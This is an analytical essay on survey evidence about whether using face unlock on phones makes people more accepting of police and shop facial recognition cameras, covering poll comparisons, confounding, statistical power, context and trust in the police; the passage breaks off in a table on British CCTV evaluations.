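Young people use face unlock the most but support police use of facial recognition the least. In the British survey, 67% of people under 75 had at least some experience of face unlock, compared with 23% of those aged 75 and over. People aged 65 and over were more likely than younger adults to think that the benefits of facial recognition outweighed the concerns, even after the institutes adjusted for education, digital skills and experience.

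The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), a survey of 3,920 people in England and Wales, found the same split. People aged 55 and over were significantly more likely than others to support police use, and those aged 16 to 34 were more likely to oppose it.

In American polls, older adults support police use of facial recognition more than younger adults do. A poll by Axios and SurveyMonkey found that 72% of people aged 65 and over supported its use by their local police, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 34. Pew found that 52% of people aged 50 and over thought widespread police use was a good idea, compared with 40% of younger adults.

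The pattern is reversed for people's own devices. CivicScience, an American polling company, found that trust in facial recognition on devices and apps fell with age. In its survey of more than 5,000 people, two-thirds disliked the idea of a phone recognizing their face.

In the four-country survey, age had only a small effect. Older people were slightly more accepting in the UK and the US, and age made no clear difference in China or Germany. The survey did not include people over 65, the most supportive group in the other polls, and its model controlled for beliefs about security and privacy, which may differ with age. The paper's discussion section describes acceptance as generally higher among the young, which does not match its regression results.

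Young people use face unlock the most and support police facial recognition the least, but this does not rule out spillover, because young and old differ in many ways besides their phones. Martin and Metzger suggest that older people may support police use because they feel more at risk from violent crime. Trust in the police also matters a great deal. In the Home Office survey, 81% of people who completely trusted the police supported police facial recognition, compared with 30% of those who did not trust them at all. If young people trust the police less, they could oppose the cameras for that reason even if face unlock made them slightly more accepting.

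Young people use face unlock heavily but don't strongly support police cameras, so any effect of face unlock is too weak to overcome whatever separates the generations. The gap in support may not be permanent, since Morning Consult (2025) found that young American voters' views had moved closer to those of older voters since 2019, but comparing polls over time has its own problems.

### How a gap can appear without any effect

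Suppose half the population likes technology and half doesn't. Among those who like it, 80% use face unlock and 60% accept police cameras. Among the rest, both figures are 40%. Suppose also that using face unlock has no effect on whether people accept police cameras, so within each half, users and non-users accept them at the same rate.

Out of 1,000 people, 500 like technology. Of these, 400 use face unlock, and 240 of those users accept police cameras. Of the 500 who don't like technology, 200 use face unlock, and 80 of those users accept the cameras. In total, 320 of the 600 face unlock users accept police cameras, or 53%.

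Among non-users, 60 of the 100 people who like technology accept the cameras, as do 120 of the other 300, for a total of 180 out of 400, or 45%. A pollster would find users eight points more accepting, although turning face unlock on or off would not change anyone's mind. The gap arises because people who like technology make up two-thirds of users but only a quarter of non-users.

Age can create the opposite false impression, that using face unlock makes people less accepting of police cameras. Suppose again that face unlock has no effect. If 80% of the younger half use it and 50% accept the cameras, while 40% of the older half use it and 70% accept the cameras, then 57% of users and 65% of non-users accept them.

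Real populations contain both patterns. Depending on which is stronger, a simple comparison of users with non-users can show a gap in either direction or no gap, regardless of how using face unlock affects acceptance of police and shop cameras.

The usual remedy is to compare similar people. Within each half of either example, the gap between users and non-users is zero, so a researcher who knew which half everyone belonged to would get the right answer. Age is easy to record, but liking technology is harder to measure, and a single question, such as whether someone enjoys trying new devices, will sort some people into the wrong half and leave part of the false gap in place. Kostka and colleagues adjusted for age but not for affinity for technology, which probably makes private use look more influential than it is in their result for the US and China. But they also adjusted for beliefs about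 facial recognition, which may hide some of the real influence of private use, and the published model doesn't show which error is larger.

Even among people of the same age who like technology equally, those who use face unlock could be more accepting of police and shop cameras, because people already comfortable with face scanning are more likely to turn face unlock on.

### What would settle the matter

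A panel study would help by comparing how views of police and shop cameras change among new face unlock users and among people who never start. Because it compares each person's later answers with their earlier ones, a steady trait such as liking technology could not create a false effect. National news about a wrongful arrest would reach both groups, so its effect would largely cancel out. However, people choose when to start using face unlock, and whatever prompts them, such as a new job that involves more technology, might also change their views.

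To test whether using face unlock changes people's views of cameras, researchers could recruit people who own a suitable phone but unlock it with a passcode, have a random half turn on face unlock for six months, and then compare the two groups' views. If about half of people accept police cameras to start with, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to detect a five-percentage-point difference by the usual statistical standards.

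Some volunteers would ignore their instructions. If only a quarter of those asked to turn on face unlock did so, a true effect of five points would produce a difference of little more than one point between the groups, and the study would need about 16 times as many people to detect it. Paying participants to comply would be much cheaper than recruiting that many. Participants who have avoided face unlock for years may also be unusually wary of facial recognition, so the result might not apply to the many people who adopted it right away.

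Researchers could instead recruit current users and have half of them go back to a passcode. That would reach ordinary users, but it would test only whether daily use keeps acceptance up. Someone who learned from face unlock that the technology works would not forget that after six months of typing a code.

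## Did acceptance of surveillance rise as face unlock spread?

Without an experiment, the spread of face unlock can serve as a rough test. In about five years, it went from something almost nobody used to something most British adults had at least tried. If using face unlock makes people more accepting of surveillance, polls should show acceptance rising over the same period, unless something else pushed opinion the other way. Checking this requires data on how many people used face unlock and when, as well as surveys that repeat the same question about surveillance over time. Few such surveys exist.

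### How quickly the habit spread

In mid-2017, a few months before the iPhone X went on sale, hardly anyone unlocked a phone by face. The consulting firm Deloitte described the use of voice, face and iris recognition on British smartphones as very low, and Biometric Update reported that less than 3% of mobile users used any of them. Deloitte predicted that people would use face recognition more often than fingerprints by the end of 2018.

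Few phones had face unlock at first. According to Biometric Update, the research firm Counterpoint estimated that 5% of the smartphones shipped in 2017 had facial recognition, and forecast 23% for 2018, 40% for 2019 and 64% for 2020. Because people keep their phones for years, the share of owners who could use face unlock rose more slowly than the share of new phones that had it.

Germany has the most comparable figures, because the digital industry association Bitkom asked smartphone users there the same question twice. In December 2019, 12% of 991 users unlocked their phones by face (Bitkom, *Jeder zweite Smartphone-Nutzer macht Daten-Backups*, 2019). In January 2021, 15% of 1,003 did (Bitkom, *Sicheres Smartphone*, 2021). Chance would normally produce a gap of up to about three points between samples of this size, so even this small rise is uncertain.

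American figures from the same period are similar. *This PIN Can Be Easily Guessed* (2020), a phone security study, found that 13% of its 1,220 participants unlocked their phone by face and 53% by fingerprint. About two years after Face ID came out, fingerprint users outnumbered face users by roughly four to one in both countries, so Deloitte's prediction was far too early.

The British numbers are higher, partly because researchers asked looser questions. *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology* (Ritchie, Cartledge and colleagues, 2021) reported that 32% of British participants surveyed around January 2020 used facial recognition to verify their identity, which could include border gates and banking apps as well as phones. The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute found that by late 2022, 62% of British adults had some or a lot of experience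 of face unlock, which may include people who tried it and went back to a passcode. The rise from under 3% to 62% therefore overstates the growth in regular use, and a rise of 40 points is a more cautious guess.

Later American figures come from weaker sources. YouGov polled 2,455 adults for CyberLink, which sells facial recognition software. About four in ten used face biometrics with a mobile app at least once a day, according to TechHQ's *Can face recognition biometrics be trusted?*. The consultancy Mercator estimated that face recognition grew from 11% of biometric authentication in 2019 to nearly 30% in 2020, PaymentsJournal reported. Over the same year, the share of people using any biometric rose from 27% to 41%. Multiplying these shares implies that face recognition use grew from about 3% of owners to 12%, but the 3% is hard to reconcile with the 13% in the phone security study.

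Despite these problems, it is fairly clear that most people who use face unlock started after 2018, and many after 2020. Polls from 2018 and 2019 therefore come close to measuring opinion before face unlock spread, but in Britain a poll from early 2020 falls partway through the change.

### Comfort held steady while trust fell

The longest British comparison comes from Kay Ritchie and Katie Gray, who in January 2026 repeated questions that Ritchie and other colleagues had asked in 2020. Participants answered the 2020 questions on a scale from 1 to 6 with no midpoint, and the researchers counted 4 or above as comfort, trust or agreement. The percentages below come from the University of Reading article. The last column gives the largest change that chance alone would normally produce if both samples were random.

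| Question about the police | 2020: 1,107 people, UK | 2026: 1,001 people, England and Wales | Change in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Comfortable with searches for people on watchlists** | 79% | Almost 80% | Less than +1 | ±3.5 |
| **Trust the police to use the technology responsibly** | 63% | About 55% | −8 | ±4.2 |
| **Agree with use in criminal investigations** | 90% | 89% | −1 | ±2.6 |
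| **Agree with use to find people who have committed a crime** | 90% | 89% | −1 | ±2.6 |
| **Agree with use to find missing persons** | 86% | 89% | +3 | ±2.8 |

Only the fall in trust is clearly larger than chance would produce. Trust fell eight points, nearly four times the standard error of the difference, which is about two points. The rise for missing persons is barely larger than its margin of error, and one borderline result among five questions is weak evidence.

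Unlike the 2020 survey, the 2026 survey also left out Scotland and Northern Ireland, but they have only about 11% of the UK's population, too small a share to explain the fall. If the 2020 sample had the same mix, then even if every participant from those two nations trusted the police, about 58% of the English and Welsh participants must have too, three points above the 2026 figure. If, more plausibly, Scottish and Northern Irish participants were ten points more trusting than the rest, leaving them out would lower the figure by only about one point.

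How the researchers recruited participants matters more. In 2020 they recruited British participants, with an average age of 34, through MTurk and Prolific, websites that pay people for small tasks. Ritchie and colleagues concede that volunteers like these may show the direction of public opinion but not its exact level. If the 2026 sample was older, the real fall in trust was probably larger than eight points, because older people tend to trust the police more with this technology. Before the trust question, the 2020 participants also read a short description saying that police must hold any stored images lawfully. If the 2026 participants did not get that reassurance, trust would have come out lower even without any change in opinion.

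Comfort and trust can diverge because the comfort question names a purpose most people like, finding people on a police list, while the trust question is about the organization doing the searching. People may have lost faith in the police for reasons unrelated to cameras. They may also have learned more about the technology. In 2019 focus groups, some British participants had seen it only in films and on television and doubted it was real. By 2026, police vans were scanning shopping streets, and news reports covered the mistakes.

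The British public did not become more accepting of police facial recognition overall as face unlock became common. Support for using it to catch criminals was already very high, so it had little room to rise. Trust had plenty of room to rise, but it fell.

### Small gains in two other surveys

The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute ran their survey in late 2022 and again in October and November 2024. The share of people who thought police facial recognition was beneficial rose from 86% to 91%. Perceived benefit stayed about level for the other five uses of AI that both waves covered.

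The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute report that concern also rose significantly for every use included in both waves. In the second wave, 39% of people were concerned about police facial recognition. The institutes combine the two measures by subtracting each person's level of concern from the level of benefit that person sees. The average difference for police facial recognition fell from 1.23 to 1.17. For detecting cancer from scans, the most popular use in both waves, it fell much further, from 1.58 to 1.34.

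One reading is that people grew warier of AI in general and that opinion of police facial recognition held up unusually well. Familiarity with face unlock could be part of the reason, but the survey data can't show whether it is, because the institutes dropped the question about face unlock from the second wave. They also switched to a different standing panel, added Northern Ireland, and recruited extra people on low incomes, with few digital skills, or from Black and Asian backgrounds. They weighted the results to match the population, but still call the comparison indicative rather than conclusive.

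The share of people who said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI also rose, from 62% in 2022 to 72% in 2024. The question covered all AI, not just facial recognition, but the results suggest that people can see more benefit in a technology while wanting tighter control of it.

The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, who oversees police use of fingerprints, DNA and face images in Scotland, has also polled the public twice. In 2025, 72% agreed with police using facial recognition in public spaces to identify people who may be wanted, up six points from 2021, according to Biometric Update's *Scottish public support the use of biometrics in policing, Commissioner survey says*. Support rose from 69% to 77% among women and from 61% to 67% among men. If each poll interviewed about 1,000 people, the overall rise is larger than the margin of error for the change, which is about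 four points.

The Scottish result fits spillover better than anything in the English data. Scotland's police authority was still considering whether to allow live facial recognition, so Scots had not become used to police vans at home. Phones could have raised acceptance by making the technology seem ordinary, but worry about crime or news of arrests in England could also have raised it. The question also mentions people who may be wanted, which encourages a favorable answer in both years. Without separate figures for people who use face unlock and people who don't, the rise can't be attributed to phones.

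Other British figures can't be read as a trend because the survey questions differed. In a 2019 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, about 70% supported police use in criminal investigations. In late 2024, 91% called police use beneficial. Two months later, the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* reported only 64% support. Respondents in late 2024 rated how beneficial the technology would be, while the Home Office asked whether people supported it, and a quarter of its respondents did not take a side.

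### Why Pew's two surveys do not form a trend

In a June 2019 Pew Research Center survey of 4,272 U.S. adults, 59% thought it acceptable for police to use facial recognition to assess security threats in public spaces, and 56% trusted them to use it responsibly (Smith, 2019, *More Than Half of U.S. Adults Trust Law Enforcement*). In Pew's 2022 report, 46% thought widespread police use would be a good idea for society. Because the 59% and 46% figures come from different questions, the 13-point gap doesn't necessarily show that support fell.

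But the 2019 question mentioned a threat and was about what was acceptable, while the 2022 question was about the effect on society if use became widespread, which is harder to endorse. Answers within the 2022 survey also varied greatly with the wording. The Pew Research Center found that 63% accepted police scanning people as they entered large events such as concerts, 61% accepted scanning at protests, and only 31% accepted scanning people walking down the street. Compared with the 59% from 2019, acceptance rose slightly or fell by almost half, depending on which of these figures is used.

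The surveys also treated uninformed people differently. In 2019, the 13% of adults who had not heard of facial recognition did not give a view but still counted in the total. Among those who had heard of it, 68% found police use acceptable. If the other 13% had learned about the technology and split the same way, the national figure would have risen from 59% to 68% without anyone changing their opinion. Rising awareness can look like normalization in any poll that counts people this way.

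Two other Pew questions are easier to compare across the surveys. In 2019, 36% of adults accepted landlords using facial recognition to track who enters or leaves an apartment building, or 41% of those who had heard of the technology. In the 2022 report, 51% favored it. Opposition to employers using it to track attendance was 41% in 2019, or 47% of those who had heard of the technology, and about half in the 2022 report. Compared with the 2019 respondents who had heard of the technology, support for the apartment use rose about ten points, while opposition to the workplace use barely changed. If phones had made people more accepting of facial recognition in general, both uses should have gained support. Pew also changed the answer wording from "acceptable" to "favor", which may explain part of the gain for apartment buildings.

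### An early claim that phones had won people over

In September 2018 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, polled 2,000 people, and 35% thought the government should regulate facial recognition "very much". From 13 to 16 December, the Center for Data Innovation polled 3,151 adult internet users through Google Surveys, and 26% supported strict limits. According to Futurism's *Americans Support Facial Recognition Tech*, Daniel Castro, the center's director, told reporters that people seemed to have warmed to the technology quickly. He thought the likely reason was that they were using it to unlock their phones and understood its convenience.

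The two polls differ by nine points, but they asked different questions. Brookings asked how much the government should regulate, while the Center for Data Innovation asked people how strongly they agreed or disagreed with statements, including one about strict limits. In the Center's poll, support for strict limits dropped from 26% to 18% when the statement added that they might come at the expense of public safety. That eight-point drop is almost as large as the supposed change between the two polls.

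Support for police use depended just as much on what people were told. In a Center for Data Innovation poll, 59% supported it if the software was always right and 39% if it was right 80% of the time, according to Biometric Update's *One in four Americans support strict government limits on facial recognition*. The article notes that the questions were too broad to support specific conclusions, and that the center is affiliated with a foundation funded largely by industry. Those donors had an interest in light regulation, but that doesn't make the figures wrong.

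Face unlock also spread far too slowly to explain the gap. If 13% of Americans unlocked their phones by face about two years after Face ID came out, the share was growing by less than two points every three months on average. Even if it grew by two points between September and December 2018, and every new user stopped wanting strong regulation, support for regulation would have dropped by two points, not nine.

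Castro's mechanism is more believable than his evidence. In a later survey for the ICO, 65% of people were comfortable with facial recognition, and many focus group participants linked their comfort to everyday uses such as unlocking phones and online banking. But they were most comfortable with checks on their own devices and at airports, which verify one person's identity. Comfort with those checks doesn't necessarily extend to police cameras.

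Some people may not distinguish face unlock from surveillance. Ritchie and colleagues ran focus groups in Britain, Australia and China in 2019 and gave participants a definition of one-to-many identification. Participants in every group still confused it at least once with one-to-one verification, the kind a phone does. For people who confuse them, a good experience with a phone could plausibly improve their view of surveillance cameras, and a bad story about police cameras could worsen their view of face unlock.

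### How small a change a poll can miss

Polls could miss even a sizable effect of face unlock. Suppose the share of people using it rises by 40 percentage points, and each new user becomes 10 points more likely to accept police cameras. National acceptance would then rise by 0.4 × 10 = 4 points.

If a pollster interviews 1,000 people before the change and another 1,000 after it, and about half accept the cameras, each poll has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 points. The standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, about 2.2 points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of ±4.4 points. The true rise of four points is within that margin, so the pollster would have only about a 43% chance of getting a statistically significant result and would more often report that nothing had changed.

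Each poll would need about 2,450 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If each new user became only five points more likely to accept the cameras, national acceptance would rise by two points, and each poll would need about 9,800. Real polls would usually need more people, because weighting a sample to match the population tends to make it less precise.

In the early years, face unlock spread too slowly for national polls to detect any effect it had on acceptance of surveillance. German use grew by three percentage points between Bitkom's two polls. If adopting face unlock made a person 10 points more likely to accept surveillance, that growth would have raised national acceptance by 0.3 points. Detecting a change that small would take more than 400,000 people in each poll.

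The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude from the flat British figure for comfort. Comfort with watchlist searches rose by less than a point between 2020 and 2026, but with the margin of error, the true change could be anywhere from about −3 to +4 points. If use of face unlock rose by 30 percentage points over those years, and each new user became 10 points more likely to be comfortable as a result, overall comfort would have risen by three points, which is within that range. With that rise in use, the data are evidence only against an effect larger than about 13 points per new user, and only if nothing else changed people's minds in the meantime.

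As face unlock spread, police forces also bought more vans, courts and regulators criticized some police methods, and the technology became more accurate. If phones added three points to trust in police use of facial recognition, other influences must have subtracted 11 to produce the eight-point fall that Ritchie and Gray found. Larger polls would measure the total change more precisely, but they could not separate the effect of phones from other effects.

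Even if every poll asked about phones, so that pollsters could follow opinion separately among people who use face unlock and people who don't, the members of each group would change over time. In a hypothetical country, 10% of people are enthusiasts, 70% of whom accept police cameras. Another 50% are in the middle, with 55% acceptance, and the remaining 40% are wary, with 40% acceptance. At first only the enthusiasts use face unlock, and a few years later the middle group does too, but nobody changes their view of police cameras.

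| | At first | A few years later |
|---|---|---|
| **People who use face unlock** | 10% of the country | 60% of the country |
| **Acceptance among users** | 70% | 57.5% |
| **Acceptance among non-users** | 48% | 40% |
| **Acceptance in the whole country** | 50.5% | 50.5% |

Acceptance falls among users because less accepting people have joined them, and among non-users because the more accepting ones have left. A pollster who had only the middle two rows might report a backlash in both groups, but researchers who interviewed the same people both times would find that none of them had changed their views.

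## Why do people accept some face cameras and reject others?

British people's comfort with police watchlist searches barely changed between 2020 and 2026. But within a single survey, answers can differ by more than 40 points depending on the place or purpose named in the question, as the theory of contextual integrity predicts. The more people judge each scanner separately, the less their opinion of one can affect their opinion of another.

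### The place and the crime

The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* used a random sample, taken in January 2025, from a panel that recruits people by postal address. Of the 9,676 adults invited in England and Wales, 3,920 gave usable answers. After weighting to match the population, the results are about as precise as those from a simple random sample of 2,700 people. Figures for the whole sample are therefore accurate to within about two percentage points, apart from any bias caused by the 60% or so who did not take part.

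Most of the 64% who favored police use in this survey said they "tend to support" it. Only 14% of all respondents supported it strongly, and 4% strongly opposed it. People with mild views could easily change their answer when they learn more about what the police plan to do.

The survey described a police van that scans passers-by for suspects. Some 88% of respondents thought this acceptable at least sometimes, but only 24% thought it always acceptable. Respondents then ticked the places where they would accept live scanning. Airports ranked highest at 81%, followed by riots at 79% and train and bus stations at 70%. Shopping centers and high streets, where police often use the vans, were at 61%, schools at 38% and residential streets at 37%. Some respondents may have left a box blank because they had no opinion, so these figures probably understate acceptance, but the order is still informative.

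The level of crime mattered as much as the place. 79% of people thought live scanning was always or usually acceptable in high-crime areas, compared with 36% for low-crime areas. Asking about both kinds of area may have encouraged people to contrast them, so the gap may be smaller when someone meets a scanning van in the street.

Even people who rejected live scanning outright often accepted it for some crimes. Of the 306 people who said the police should never use it to find suspects, more than half accepted it for murder when shown a list of crimes, and only 30% still refused it for every crime. Asking only the general question would have overstated firm opposition.

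### The purpose

In *Public Perceptions Can Guide Regulation of Public Facial Recognition*, Northwestern University law professor Kugler (2023) studied what kinds of government facial recognition the public would tolerate. The survey asked 958 Americans how comfortable they were with 15 uses, shown one at a time in random order.

More than 75% of respondents were comfortable with facial recognition at airport customs, and as many were comfortable with a public hospital using it to identify an unconscious patient. Fewer than 40% were comfortable with a city identifying the audience at a show in a public park to send them donation requests and advertisements, even though this involved no police and no obvious threat to anyone. People also disliked a city government identifying those who attended a political rally or a support group meeting. All three unpopular uses concerned people in open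 public places, so most respondents did not accept the argument that nobody has privacy in public.

The table compares pairs of uses with the same scanner. The figures for England and Wales come from the Home Office survey. The American figures come from Kugler, whose store figures are from an earlier survey. The questions differed, so the gaps are only roughly comparable.

| Who scans | More accepted | Less accepted | Gap in points |
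|---|---|---|---|
| **Police, England and Wales** | Live scanning at airports: 81% | Live scanning on residential streets: 37% | 44 |
| **Police, England and Wales** | Live scanning in high-crime areas: 79% | Live scanning in low-crime areas: 36% | 43 |
| **American authorities** | Naming a homicide suspect: 78.3% | Fining jaywalkers: 41.2% | 37.1 |
| **American stores** | Spotting known shoplifters: 58.9% | Targeting advertisements: 25.8% | 33.1 |
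| **American police** | Naming a car thief from a photograph: 71.8% | Finding the same thief through live city cameras: 68.5% | 3.3 |

In the last pair, searching every public camera in a city for one man exposes far more people than matching his photograph, yet comfort was only three points lower. Kugler followed this up in August 2023 with 642 people, adding a search of stored video that mapped where a suspect had been over the past week. On a scale from 1 to 4, average comfort was 2.94 for identifying the suspect, 2.84 for finding his current location and 2.83 for tracing his past week. The reason for a search affected people's comfort far more than how much it collected.

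This makes it less likely that the public cares much about the technical difference between a phone's one-to-one check and a camera's one-to-many search. But Kugler did not test that difference directly, because all three of his techniques were forms of identification.

British opinion in 2019 was just as uneven. Ritchie and colleagues quote figures showing that 70% supported police use and 50% supported use at airports, but only 7% supported it in supermarkets, 6% in schools and 4% at work. The supermarket question was about stores tracking their customers, which is closer to Kugler's advertising example than to his shoplifting one.

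In *A First Look into Users' Perceptions of Facial Recognition*, Seng, Al-Ameen and Wright (2021) covered more everyday situations. They wrote 35 scenarios based on news reports, and 314 American crowdworkers each rated 14 of them on seven-point scales in the summer of 2019. Participants were more comfortable with a library that used face scans to recommend books than with a gas station that used them to choose advertisements. At public events, they were more comfortable when the scenario explained that the tracking was for safety and law enforcement, although the difference was barely statistically significant.

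Mentioning shoplifting and violence did not produce a significant rise in comfort with face cameras in stores. This may be because only about 85 people would have rated each version of the store scenario, too few to detect a modest effect reliably.

### The people behind the camera

A camera's purpose explains why the same person accepts one use and rejects another, but trust better explains why people disagree about the same use. In the Home Office survey, support fell from 81% among people who trusted the police most to 30% among those who trusted them least. Even in the least trusting group, only 39% were opposed, and about three in ten took neither side.

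A month later, a survey of 3,216 people across the UK for the ICO found a similar gap. Among people with a positive view of the police, 81% were comfortable with police use, compared with 34% of people with a negative view. Age, nation and contact with the criminal justice system made no significant difference. The Home Office did find differences by age, and its random sample is a better guide than the ICO's online panel, which used quotas.

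*Live facial recognition* (Bradford, Yesberg and colleagues, 2020) looked more closely at trust, using a survey of 1,092 Londoners. Just under 60% found live scanning acceptable, according to LSE's *Support for increased police powers depends on public trust* (2020). Worry about privacy was the main reason for rejecting it. People who saw the police as trustworthy and legitimate, meaning entitled to their power and likely to use it properly, seemed to worry less or to accept the cameras anyway.

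In a summary of the study, Yesberg, Jackson and Bradford write that views of the police predicted acceptance much better than concern about crime did. This is consistent with the large effect of purpose, because most people find a murder hunt a better reason for scanning than jaywalking, whether or not they fear crime themselves. But someone who fears crime and distrusts the police may not want them to have the cameras.

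Trust does not necessarily cause support. All these surveys measured the two at the same time, so they have the same weakness as comparisons between people who use face unlock and people who don't. Someone who generally respects authority may both trust the police and like their cameras. Kugler found that Americans who thought authority should be obeyed were more comfortable with government facial recognition, while race and gender made no significant difference.

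One result suggests that people think about the officer as well as the equipment. Of the police uses, the phone app that British officers use on people they have stopped looks most like face unlock, because the officer points one phone at one person who knows about it. Yet it was the least popular police use in the Home Office survey. Only 17% thought the app always acceptable, compared with 36% for searches of recorded images, and 11% thought the app never acceptable. Participants in the ICO's focus groups worried about "bad apples" in the police and about how far they could trust an individual officer.

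### The party in power

Trust in government can also depend on who runs it. Goetzen, Dooley and Redmiles (2021), in *Ctrl-Shift*, studied whether Americans accepted the government collecting data about everyone to assess who might be a terrorist threat. They combined a Pew survey from June 2019 with their own surveys from 2020 and 2021, which used the same wording. Republicans were more accepting than Democrats in 2019 and 2020, when Donald Trump was president. In June 2021, under Joe Biden, Republicans were less accepting. The gap was nine percent in each direction, according to ID Tech Wire, a biometrics industry news site.

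The party reversal is more reliable than the study's other results. Acceptance of the terrorism program fell overall between 2019 and 2020, but the data source also changed then, from Pew's panel to a commercial one. Nothing changed significantly overall between 2020 and 2021, when the panel stayed the same. The reversal happened in that second period, so a change of panel can't explain it. The January 2021 attack on the Capitol might explain it by changing whom Republicans and Democrats pictured when they read "terrorist threat".

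ID Tech Wire's columnist speculated that views of police facial recognition could reverse with the presidency, producing a stark partisan divide under a Republican. The evidence so far suggests otherwise. In Pew's survey of November 2021, with Biden in office, 48% of Republicans and 43% of Democrats thought widespread police use was a good idea. Republicans had also been more accepting of police use in Pew's 2019 survey, under Trump. If views followed the presidency, Democrats should have been more favorable than Republicans in 2021. Most American police answer to cities and counties, so the party in the White House may seem irrelevant.

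### Whether bad news changes minds

If people accept facial recognition only because they think it never fails, learning about its errors should turn them against it. In January 2023, Kugler had 608 Americans read one of three short descriptions of the technology. One described it as highly accurate with good photographs. The other two described continuing errors, especially with women and ethnic minorities, with one emphasizing missed matches and the other false matches. Each description was true but one-sided.

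The descriptions changed how effective people thought the technology was. Only 3% of those who read the favorable one called facial recognition "not very effective", compared with about a quarter of those who read about errors. People who read about errors were also less comfortable with each of the five uses Kugler asked about, but the effect was small. The description accounted for 1.7% to 3.4% of the variation in comfort, depending on the use, and most people remained comfortable with most of the uses. Because Kugler compared bad news with good news, the effect of bad news alone was probably even smaller.

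Reading about racial bias had a clearer effect in an experiment with 496 American crowdworkers in February 2021. All of them read a neutral description of facial recognition, and 235 also read that the technology makes more errors with racial minorities and could harm them. On a five-point scale, average acceptance of facial recognition in general was 2.94 without the message and 2.49 with it. The effect did not depend on whether people were authoritarian, libertarian or comfortable with inequality.

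The same participants also rated five specific uses, such as police checking public spaces for threats. The message lowered acceptance of these uses only from 2.72 to 2.49, about half as much as it lowered opinion of the technology in general. Similarly, a good experience with face unlock could improve people's opinion of facial recognition in general while doing much less for their support of police cameras. A survey that measured only general opinion would then exaggerate the spillover.

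Both experiments measured opinion minutes after people read a paragraph. They can't show how long the effect lasts, or how people respond to news about a named person who spent months in jail.

### Two polls that seem to disagree

Two polls by the polling company Opinium in spring 2026 gave very different impressions. In one, commissioned by a face-verification vendor, 73% backed police use of facial recognition and 67% backed its use to unlock devices. In the other, about 60% saw a step toward a surveillance state. Companies and campaigners can therefore each cite an Opinium poll that seems to support their position.

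Both figures can be right. If the polls drew on the same public, at least 33% of people must have backed police use and seen a step toward a surveillance state, because 73% and 60% add up to 133%. People can consistently hold both views because one question is about police use, which most people associate with catching criminals, and the other is about where such uses may lead. Someone can want the police to find a murderer this year and still worry about what a government might do with the same cameras in ten years.

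In the ICO's survey, people who worried about civil liberties were less comfortable with police facial recognition, but most still accepted it. Some 78% of respondents agreed that it was a helpful and necessary tool for public safety, and more than half agreed that it infringed on civil liberties and privacy. Of those who thought it infringed on civil liberties, 56% were still comfortable with the police using it, compared with 80% of those who disagreed.

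The vendor had a commercial interest in a favorable result. Even when a poll's wording is unbiased, the client chooses the questions, and questions about uses tend to produce higher approval than questions about consequences.

The vendor's poll also counts against the idea that unlocking phones by face leads people to accept police facial recognition. More people backed police use than device unlocking, so at least 6% accepted police use but not unlocking. The ICO found the reverse order, with 71% comfortable with phone unlocking and 63% with police use. The surveys differ on which use is more popular, but neither suggests that people must like face unlock before they can like police cameras.

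### What could still carry over from the phone

Large gaps in acceptance between uses make spillover less likely, but they don't rule it out. If using face unlock made people five percentage points more likely to accept every kind of face camera, acceptance would rise from 81% to 86% at airports and from 37% to 42% on residential streets. The gap would still be 44 points, so a survey would show the same dependence on context as before.

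People also have a general attitude to facial recognition, which using it on a phone might influence. The average of the 15 ratings in Kugler's first study had a reliability of 0.925, where 1 is perfect, which implies an average correlation of about 0.45 between pairs of ratings. People who were relatively comfortable with a school scanning faces at the door were therefore likely to be relatively comfortable with police searching a marathon crowd, even though nearly everyone liked some uses better than others. Any spillover from phones to other uses probably works through this general attitude.

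Experience with one use of face cameras seems to affect mainly how people feel about that use. Seng and colleagues found that people who had encountered a scenario in real life were clearly more comfortable with it than people who had not. Some of that gap probably reflects which uses are common, because more people have encountered face unlock than store tracking, and people also tend to like face unlock better. People may also avoid uses they dislike. One participant was willing to unlock her laptop by face because she had had no trouble doing so on her phone. Her comfort did carry over, but between two devices she owned.

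Accepting a face scan in one setting seems to do little to make people accept it in another, even when both scans check a person's own identity. Kugler asked his 958 participants to imagine choosing between a face scan and an ordinary check. At airport customs, three-quarters chose the scan when the line for an officer was 25 minutes long, and a smaller majority chose it when there was no line. Only about a third chose it to check in at a public hospital or to file their taxes. Many Americans had been unlocking their phones by face for years by then, but most participants still preferred a receptionist at the hospital. These choices were hypothetical, so they may overstate how many people would avoid the scan in practice.

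A loss of trust in the police could easily cancel a modest gain in support from people using face unlock on their phones. In the Home Office survey, support for police facial recognition was about 73% among people who trusted the police completely or somewhat, and about 42% among people who trusted them little or not at all. If 10% of the public lost their trust and came to think like other distrustful people, support would fall by about three points. That would cancel the gain if face unlock use rose by 30 points and each new user became 10 points more likely to support police facial recognition.

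Paik, Mays and Katz used the word "normalization" in the title of their survey article on biometrics, *Invasive Yet Inevitable?*, but a single survey can't show a change in opinion. And if people go along with face scanning because they think it is inevitable, that is resignation rather than normalization.

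## Do people who live with police face cameras come to accept them?

It is hard to tell whether using face unlock changes people's views, because they choose whether to turn it on. Comparing residents' views before and after police put cameras in their town is a fairer test of normalization, because residents rarely choose whether the cameras are installed. When researchers did this for ordinary street cameras in Britain about 20 years ago, support for the cameras and worry about privacy both fell a little.

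The evidence on facial recognition is weaker. None of the surveys from South Wales, London or Croydon measured residents' views both before and after police began scanning faces there. They can only compare people in heavily scanned places with people elsewhere, and the differences are small or uncertain. In China, many people accept the technology but still want protection from it.

### Ordinary street cameras

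In 1998 the Home Office announced a program that made £170 million available for 684 projects to install closed-circuit television (CCTV), and it later commissioned criminologists to evaluate 13 of them. *Assessing the impact of CCTV* (Gill and Spriggs, 2005) reports surveys in nine residential areas and three town or city centers. Researchers questioned about 4,400 people before the camera poles went up and about 4,300 people 14 to 20 months later, by which time most systems had been running for a year.

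The share of people who were very or fairly happy about the cameras fell in 11 of the 12 areas, and the simple average across the areas fell from 90% to 84%. The table shows the eight residential areas where researchers also asked beforehand whether the cameras would reduce crime and afterwards whether they had.

| Area | Happy with cameras, before | Happy with cameras, after | Thought crime would fall | Thought crime had fallen |
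|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Area A** | 89.2% | 68.9% | 77.9% | 44.3% |
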